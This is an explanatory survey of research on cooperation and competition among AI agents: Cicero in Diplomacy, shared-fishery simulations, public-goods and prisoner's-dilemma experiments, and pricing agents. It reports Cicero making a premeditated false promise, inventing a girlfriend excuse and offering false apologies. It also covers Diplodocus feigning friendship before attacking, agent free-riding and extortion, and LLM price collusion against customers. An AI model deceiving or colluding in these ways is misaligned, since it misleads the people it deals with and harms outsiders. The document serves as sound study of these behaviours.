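Suppose England wants to move an army into Belgium, where a French army stands. One army against one is a standoff. If Germany orders a neighbouring army to support the attack, it becomes two against one and the French army has to leave. Players therefore make little progress without help from their rivals. Before each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their orders at once. Germany can promise support and not give it, and England finds out only when it is too late to change its own orders.

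The player controlling England has to work out what Germany's player wants, what they intend to do this turn and what might change their mind. The rules also prevent binding commitment, one of the four capabilities for cooperation that Dafoe and colleagues list, so players have to base trust on talk and past behaviour.

As in Overcooked, self-play alone would not have prepared Cicero to play with people. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that a self-play program that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people, even without talking.

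### Predicting moves from a conversation

During each negotiation, Cicero goes through four steps, and it plans again whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. A network predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's own conversations.
2. A planning method called piKL adjusts these predictions for what each player stands to gain, and Cicero picks its own orders in response.
3. A language model writes messages that fit the planned orders.
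4. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

The network in the first step learned to imitate people from records of online games, about 40,000 of which included dialogue. A network that only imitates people is easy to exploit. The team's *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describe a position in which the network gave a 94% probability to England moving an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to move the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave the move to Belgium an 85% probability. In the recorded games, people usually say thank you after a real agreement, so the network had learned to predict a move when a player was thanked for agreeing to it.

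### How piKL keeps play human-like

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, and the Minecraft researchers later used it to model human builders. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to do what people usually do. Player i's objective is

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, π_−i stands for everyone else's policies, and u_i is the player's expected score. The anchor policy τ_i is the imitation network's prediction of what a person would do in this position after this conversation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor:

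D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number λ sets how much a departure costs. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the policy with the highest U is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from action a.

Suppose Germany has promised to support England and can either do so or attack. The network predicts that people in this situation will keep their promise 90% of the time. Germany's expected share of the game's total score is 0.30 if it attacks and 0.25 if it supports England. Let λ be 0.05.

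- If Germany copies the anchor and attacks 10% of the time, there is no penalty and U is 0.255.
- If Germany always attacks, it expects 0.30 but pays a penalty of 0.05 × ln 10, so U is only 0.185.
- The best policy multiplies the odds of attacking by e^(0.05/0.05), or 2.72. Germany then attacks 23% of the time, and U is 0.258.

The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Odds of attacking multiplied by | Probability of attacking |
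|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 0.94 |

Cicero has no direct measure of how calculating a particular opponent is, so it averages over six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3. In this example, it would put the chance of an attack at about 0.6. Germany's promise makes support more likely under the anchor, and the gain from breaking that promise makes support less likely again, but Cicero never labels a message as true or false.

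This combination seems to describe people well. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) notes that, for some values of λ, piKL predicts human moves at least as well as imitation does and plays much better.

In a real game the other players' policies change, because England's and Germany's best moves depend on each other. Cicero therefore repeats the calculation 256 times with each opponent, updating both players' policies as it goes. It treats each opponent separately because the conversations are private. If Cicero and Germany are plotting against France, Cicero must predict France's moves without assuming that France knows about the plot.

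Cicero then chooses its own orders by a looser rule, taking the action with the highest u + λ ln τ, where λ is only 0.003. In Germany's position, attacking would score 0.293 and supporting 0.250, so Cicero would attack. The penalty for choosing the action with 10% probability under the anchor, rather than the one with 90%, is only 0.003 × ln 9, or 0.7% of the total score. The penalty therefore does far more to keep Cicero's predictions of other people human-like than to make Cicero do what it has said it will do.

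### Turning planned moves into messages

A language model trained only on human messages would write like an average player and might propose impossible moves. Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero's language model an extra input called an "intent", which lists planned actions for Cicero and for the person it is writing to. If the intent is for Italy to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, Italy's message to Austria might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

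People's messages weren't labeled with the intents behind them, so the researchers trained another network to infer them. The orders that players later submitted weren't reliable labels, because some players had lied. To reduce this problem, the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely they were to be followed on the next turn by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." With this and other changes, the inferred orders matched the content of test messages 97% of the time, up from 77%.

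During a game, the planner supplies the intent for the current turn, which consists of moves for Cicero and for the recipient of the message. Cicero's moves are the orders it currently plans to submit. For the recipient, Cicero considers moves that player might plausibly make and picks the one that would help Cicero most. The message therefore proposes something the other player has some reason to accept. For later turns, however, the intents come from a network that imitates people and does no planning.

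Two Diplomacy experts from the team rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version had written each one. When the language model was given intents and information about the board, 93% of its messages were consistent with Cicero's plan and 37% were of notably high quality. The figures for a plain language model were 76% and 21%.

Cicero still filtered its messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense, and in the league games they blocked 53% of the messages they screened. Another filter blocked messages that would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. A third filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's moves and, when much depended on the wording, discarded the worst three of eight candidates. This last filter was necessary because an honest message can give away a planned attack.

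### Forty games with people

Cicero played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 in a league with five-minute negotiations. Each game ended after a fixed number of turns, and players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held, so a player with twelve centres scored four times as much as a player with six. Cicero's average share was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%.

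Cicero ranked tenth of the 83 competitors, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. It was in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The players didn't know that one of them was a program. The website mentions that it takes part in AI research, but Meta revealed Cicero's identity only afterwards. Brown and colleagues explain that in earlier experiments without dialogue, some people had tried to find the program so they could attack it. The secrecy made the comparison fairer, but it also means that the league results describe how people treat Cicero when they think it is a person.

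Talking improved Cicero's coordination with other players, though not to the human level. The researchers counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Cicero averaged 2.6 of these supported moves per game. It would have averaged 2.1 if it had used the orders it planned before any talk each turn. Human players averaged 3.5.

### What people did when they knew

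In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero was as good at negotiating as it was at playing Diplomacy. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, filled the other seats with copies of Cicero, and told everyone that programs were playing. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled.

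To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiations started. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient adopted it and had not already planned that move. A second program flagged a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move and then didn't.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
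|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People followed one another's suggestions about twice as often as they followed Cicero's. Part of the difference may be due to players' suspicion of Cicero, which they became good at spotting as a game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. They also ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another and only three could send messages. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero may respond to messages less than people do, so this result is weak evidence about negotiating with humans.

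The commitment figures favour Cicero, but they are not very reliable. When the researchers checked the program's flags, only 51% were correct, and the program could detect a broken alliance only if someone had named a specific move.

People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Some of this difference may be because Cicero contradicted itself, which can look like deceit. In a test game, it proposed that Italy move an army to Venice, then said it was "not a fan" of the move.

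People sent one another 45 messages that they admitted were lies, and the recipients caught only five. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. This belief was roughly right, because Cicero did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

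### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, quote a stronger claim from a member of the team, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They went through Meta's game records and found several exchanges that seem to contradict both statements:

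- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they could attack.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

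The first case is the most serious. Park and colleagues call it premeditated because Cicero had already made its plan with Germany when it made the promise to England, so a later change of plan can't explain it. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth, which doesn't require the system to have intentions. The promise seems to fit this definition, although a few selected exchanges can't show how systematic the behavior was.

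The order of events is weaker evidence about what the planner was doing, because a promise to help if somebody invades concerns what Cicero might do later, and the planner did not plan beyond the current turn. The language model may also have contradicted the planned moves. In Meta's test, the filter meant to catch such contradictions missed about a third of them. But even if the false promise was an accident, that isn't wholly reassuring, because the filter for strategic value judged messages by their effect on the recipient's moves and did not check whether they were true. A false promise that passed the other filters and left England exposed would have scored well on that filter.

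Cicero's answer mentioned a girlfriend because its language model imitated players in the recorded games, who chatted about their lives. Brown and colleagues blocked about a hundred words and phrases to reduce such inventions. The answer was still false, and it helped maintain the impression that Cicero was human, which Meta's experiment depended on.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that when Cicero planned to attack someone, it produced honest messages about the attack. The strategic filter rejected them all, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players frequently forgave it. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the excuse from its training data, where people often say this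 after a silence.

The apology shows that intents, which tie a message to planned moves, don't constrain what Cicero says about the past, its reasons or itself. If the commitment figures can be trusted, "largely honest" therefore fairly describes how Cicero talked about its orders for the current turn. "Never intentionally backstab" is misleading even if the planner never set out to lie, because Cicero chose its orders afresh each turn and gave very little weight to what it had said before.

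Deception in Diplomacy doesn't require words either, so a filter on messages can't prevent all of it. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version without dialogue. It moved into his territory, then repeatedly supported his units in ways that had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, it launched a crippling attack.

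Cicero's planner can also help detect other players' lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) compares the moves a player proposes with the moves Cicero predicts that player will make. If Germany offers England support but would gain more by attacking, England has reason to suspect a lie. Germany may still be sincere, because players sometimes give up a gain to preserve an alliance.

### Language models without Cicero's training

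Cicero needed millions of human messages and a planner built specifically for Diplomacy. Later projects have tried to reduce these requirements. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lists one system that learns through self-play and another that needs only light additional training. It also introduces software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training.

A model can play Diplomacy well without negotiating well. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared models with negotiation switched on and off. OpenAI's o1 was one of the strong planners in the test, but when it had to negotiate, it gave fewer orders of every kind and finished with far fewer supply centres. Other models sometimes did as well or slightly better with negotiation. The paper suggests that the volume of messages overwhelmed o1. It also found that models often kept to simple patterns of communication instead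 of adjusting after a betrayal or a new alliance. Models released since then may cope better.

It is harder to say how honest such models are. In *SPIN-Bench*, another language model labelled 1,864 messages and judged that more than 98% of each model's messages fitted its stated objectives. But a deceptive message can fit an objective too. If a model aims to win Germany's trust before attacking it, a warm promise of peace fits perfectly. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many studies of language models focus more on the final result than on the negotiation. Checking each promise against the orders that follow, as Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to do for Cicero, would measure honesty more directly.

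## Whether language-model agents can share a fishery

People who fish the same lake can all do well for years or ruin it together, whereas only one power can win a game of Diplomacy outright. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates this problem in GovSim, where five copies of a language model share a lake. Sharing the lake is a mixed-motive game, like sharing the washing-up. The agents can talk, but nothing enforces their promises.

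### Three months on the lake

The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the five agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The agents can take half of the stock each month without shrinking it, so a full lake supports a catch of 10 tonnes each. The table compares a group that catches this amount with one that tries to catch 12 tonnes each.

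| Month | Stock | Catch at 10 each | Stock | Catch at 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

After three months the second group has caught slightly more, 160 tonnes to 150, but it has no fish left. The first group can keep fishing and catch a total of 600 tonnes in a year, or 120 per agent.

Overfishing is more tempting when only one agent does it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tonnes while the other four take 10 each, which leaves a stock of 80 for the next month. To refill the lake, the group has to cut its next catch from 50 tonnes to 30. If the agents share the cut equally, each loses 4 tonnes. The overfisher is still 6 tonnes better off, while the other four have lost 16 between them.

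### Who kept the lake alive in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each on the lake and two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The table shows the five models that lasted the full year in at least one run of the main comparison.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
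| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

The other eight models usually exhausted the resource in the first month. All of these models are now old, so the figures show where the research started.

Poor foresight, as well as greed, could explain these failures. Piatti and colleagues also asked each model, on its own, to choose a sustainable catch, and even the best model did so at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this question kept the resource going for longer. That fits the researchers' view that most models couldn't foresee the long-term effects of their catches. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation can't show that this skill was the cause.

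Discussion reduced overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from talking. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

The agreements were fragile, though. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before they were joined by a fifth, which had been told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

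### "What if everyone did this?"

People often judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did the same, which moral philosophers call universalization. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by adding a statement to the agents' memories that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

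This is a large effect. The prompt suggested a way of thinking, but it also included the sustainable limit, which many of the models had been unable to work out, so the improvement may come from having the right number. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models only the question or only the limit. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a harder version of GovSim that omits both the hint and the discussion.

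A learning algorithm can also build in the question of what happens if everyone does the same. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes simple reinforcement learners, without language models, that fish in a reconstruction of the same lake. The algorithm learns one action for all five agents, so it only considers outcomes in which they all act alike. Each agent catches the full 120 tonnes. This result depends on all five agents using the algorithm, which a selfish newcomer would not do.

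### Newer models that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a modified lake. Each agent needed 7 tonnes a month and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings couldn't cover that. In half of the main runs, the agents could also propose and vote on laws written as short computer programs. A law might cap catches, fine anyone who exceeded the cap, or expel a member.

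Without laws, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still active in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% of runs it did so without any agent starving. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 rates, because the rules differ and Rehm pooled strong and weak models. But they show that newer models still don't manage the fishery reliably.

With laws, the share of runs without starvation rose to 75.0%. One would hope for this kind of benefit from institutions, one of the four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues list. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons (p = 0.21).

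Laws barely helped when the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, and only 2.5% of these runs avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member but nearly always voted against it. Rehm then replayed the vote on one such law in different forms. The law passed 8% of the time when it required a named agent to leave at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

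Two changes each raised the groups' survival rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave each group a reserve of 100 tonnes, which the group usually shared out. The other let the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, but every group that survived this way did so by removing members.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Several experiments from 2025 suggested that this makes models less cooperative. They used public-goods games, in which players pay into a common pool instead of taking from one. A player's payoff is

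π = (e − c) + αC / N

where e is the money each player starts with, c is what this player contributes, C is the group's total contribution, N is the number of players and α is the factor that multiplies the pool.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round. If all seven share one pool, each token contributed brings the group 1.6 tokens (α = 1.6) but returns only 0.23 to its contributor. Everyone ends up with 32 tokens if they all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. In each of the 15 rounds, agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. In the table, a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer counts as free-riding.

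| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but o3-mini contributed more on average when its reasoning effort was higher. If reasoning itself caused the selfishness, we would expect o3-mini to contribute less at higher effort, although a single run at high effort is weak evidence.

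In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without reasoning from the same developers. Each model played a single-round public-goods game in a group of four, with α = 2. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
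| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, but in evenly mixed groups the overall contribution rate still fell from about 58% to below 50%.

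A game played only once is a poor test of whether a model can cooperate, because keeping the money is always best for the individual. The reasoning models may have just found the standard game-theory answer. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step, and its contributions fell from 96% to 33% with fifteen steps. But in their five-step example, the last step told the model to "ensure self-interest", so the instructions may have caused some of the drop.

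Claude's small drop suggests that the developer matters too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Rates also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A company that upgrades its agent could therefore find that it cooperates much more or much less than before.

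The last of the ten rounds reveals the most, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, as an agent would if it cooperated only to do better in later rounds.

In games played only once, reasoning and ordinary models no longer seem to differ in how much they cooperate, because both now defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas and found that they consistently defected, whether or not they reasoned first.

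Training that has little to do with reasoning can also reduce cooperation. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of small open models, with copies of each model playing together for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point among models trained only to predict text, 8 points among those also trained on example answers, and 11 points among those trained further on preferences or rewards. The largest models had only 8 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

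Self-interest can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by others. The agents lost nothing by sending it and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 agents completed 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperators would have, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks once it had the information.

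Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withheld information. But in their test of this, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made all the requests and the models only had to answer them. Automating the requests should not make the group do worse, so it may have disrupted o3-mini's behaviour in some other way.

Reasoning seems to help models work out which behavior benefits them most under the rules they are given. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperation is best for the individual too. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that reasoning models went from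 no cooperation to perfect coordination once they could send messages. The claim that reasoning makes models selfish therefore holds in games that reward selfishness but not in all games, and developers can change both the rules and the training.

### Why two learners end up defecting

Language models start these games with habits from their training, whereas a simpler agent that starts with none can learn to cooperate or defect from its score alone. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

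Cooperation can earn more points than defection if the game continues. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round and the partner plays tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns an average total of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points. Always defecting earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3 + 9 = 12.

The difficulty is that neither learner starts with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. Suppose the first agent copies its partner's last move with probability t and otherwise defects, while the partner cooperates with probability q. Over a long game, their average scores per round are

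first agent: 1 + 2q − tq

partner: 1 + 2tq − q

An ordinary learner checks how its score would change if it adjusted its own policy slightly, and moves in the direction that raises the score. For the first agent, the slope with respect to t is −q, which is negative whenever the partner cooperates at all, because returning a favour lowers the first agent's score by a point. The partner's slope is 2t − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate only while the first agent returns more than half of its favours. The first agent soon returns fewer than that, and then the partner learns to defect too.

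In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns. With a step size of 0.5, the first agent expects the partner's next policy to be q′ = q + 0.5(2t − 1), and it judges its own policy by its score against q′. Its slope becomes

−q′ + (2 − t)

The first term is what the agent loses by returning favours, and the second is what it gains by teaching the partner to cooperate. If t is 0.6 and q is 0.5, then q′ is 0.6 and the slope is −0.6 + 1.4 = 0.8. The agent therefore raises t by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. The table shows both cases, with every probability kept between 0 and 1.

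| Update | Two ordinary learners: t | q | First agent uses LOLA: t | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The ordinary learners end up defecting every time. The LOLA agent gets its partner to learn to cooperate every time, but itself cooperates only three-quarters of the time. It earns 2.25 points a round and the partner 1.5. The partner keeps cooperating because it would get only 1 by defecting. Game theorists call this kind of strategy extortion, so an agent that takes account of how its partner learns doesn't necessarily treat that partner fairly.

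### Learning from a mixture of partners

LOLA relies on an assumption about how the partner learns, which is wrong if the partner also uses LOLA. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, avoid this by letting agents infer what their partner is like during the game. Each agent is a small network that takes everything that has happened so far as input. It plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple partners with randomly chosen strategies, such as usually cooperating after both sides have defected, and its input doesn't identify which kind of partner it has.

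Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues explain the result by training agents in stages:

1. An agent that practises with many simple partners learns to identify each one and adjust to it within a game.
2. This flexibility makes it exploitable. A second agent, trained only against the first, learns to extort it.
3. When two extorting agents train together, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating more.

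When the researchers removed the simple partners, or told each agent at the start who it was facing, the agents learned to defect. Cooperation therefore depended on varied partners, as it seems to in Overcooked, but for a different reason. An Overcooked agent adapts so that it can help its partner, whereas here an agent's ability to adapt gives its partner some influence over it. The experiments used small networks and one game with two moves, so it is unclear whether language models would learn to cooperate the same way.

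Changing the rules may be a more dependable way to get cooperation than relying on agents' learned habits. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation: repeated play, reputations, a mediator that acts for the players, and contracts. Contracts and mediation worked best. For example, suppose two players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. With these transfers included, a player ends up with 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does. Even a selfish player then does better by cooperating, provided someone enforces the contract.

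Repeated play was much less effective when agents kept changing partners, which is a concern for agents that will deal with strangers online. The Concordia contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, tested language-model agents in social dilemmas described in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) used the contest to study how well such agents cooperate in new situations and with new partners.

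### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of agents can also settle on a convention without a leader or a contract. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language-model agents met in pairs and succeeded if both picked the same name from a list. Groups of 24 came to agree on one name, even when the list had ten names.

The models had slight individual biases towards some names, and repeated interaction amplified them, so the winning name wasn't random. An agent that succeeds with a name is more likely to use it with its next partner, who may then adopt it too. Testing one agent at a time could therefore miss a bias that becomes strong in a group.

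The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two names, added a committed minority that always used the other, and looked for the smallest minority that could overturn the convention. In a group of 24, they counted it as overturned once 95% of the last 72 meetings had succeeded after the minority arrived. A minority can succeed because each meeting with one of its members gives another agent a reason to doubt that the old name will work next time. That is useful if the old convention was harmful, but someone who controls enough of the agents could also change a convention that suits everyone else.

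### When cooperation harms outsiders

Agents can cooperate well and still make people outside the group worse off. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated in an attack during a test. A more ordinary danger is that agents setting prices for competing shops will learn to keep those prices high.

Suppose two ice-cream sellers use such agents. A cone costs £1 to make, and 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices match. The table shows each seller's profit, with seller A's first.

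| | B charges £3 | B charges £2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges £3** | £100, £100 | £0, £150 |
| **A charges £2.50** | £150, £0 | £75, £75 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. If the sellers meet only once, each does better by undercutting the other. If they meet every day, each can expect the other to answer a price cut today with one tomorrow, so both may stay at £3. Together they earn £50 more than they would at £2.50, all of it from their customers. Whether this counts as successful cooperation depends on whether we include the customers' welfare as well as the sellers'.

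Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple reinforcement learners can reach prices above the competitive level, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models reach such prices quickly and without instructions to collude. The models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions also substantially affected how far prices rose.

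This makes collusion hard to police. A shopkeeper could write a reasonable-sounding prompt and unintentionally overcharge customers, and investigators would find no agreement between the sellers. Stopping the agents from messaging each other might not help either, because each can watch the other's prices and learn how it reacts.
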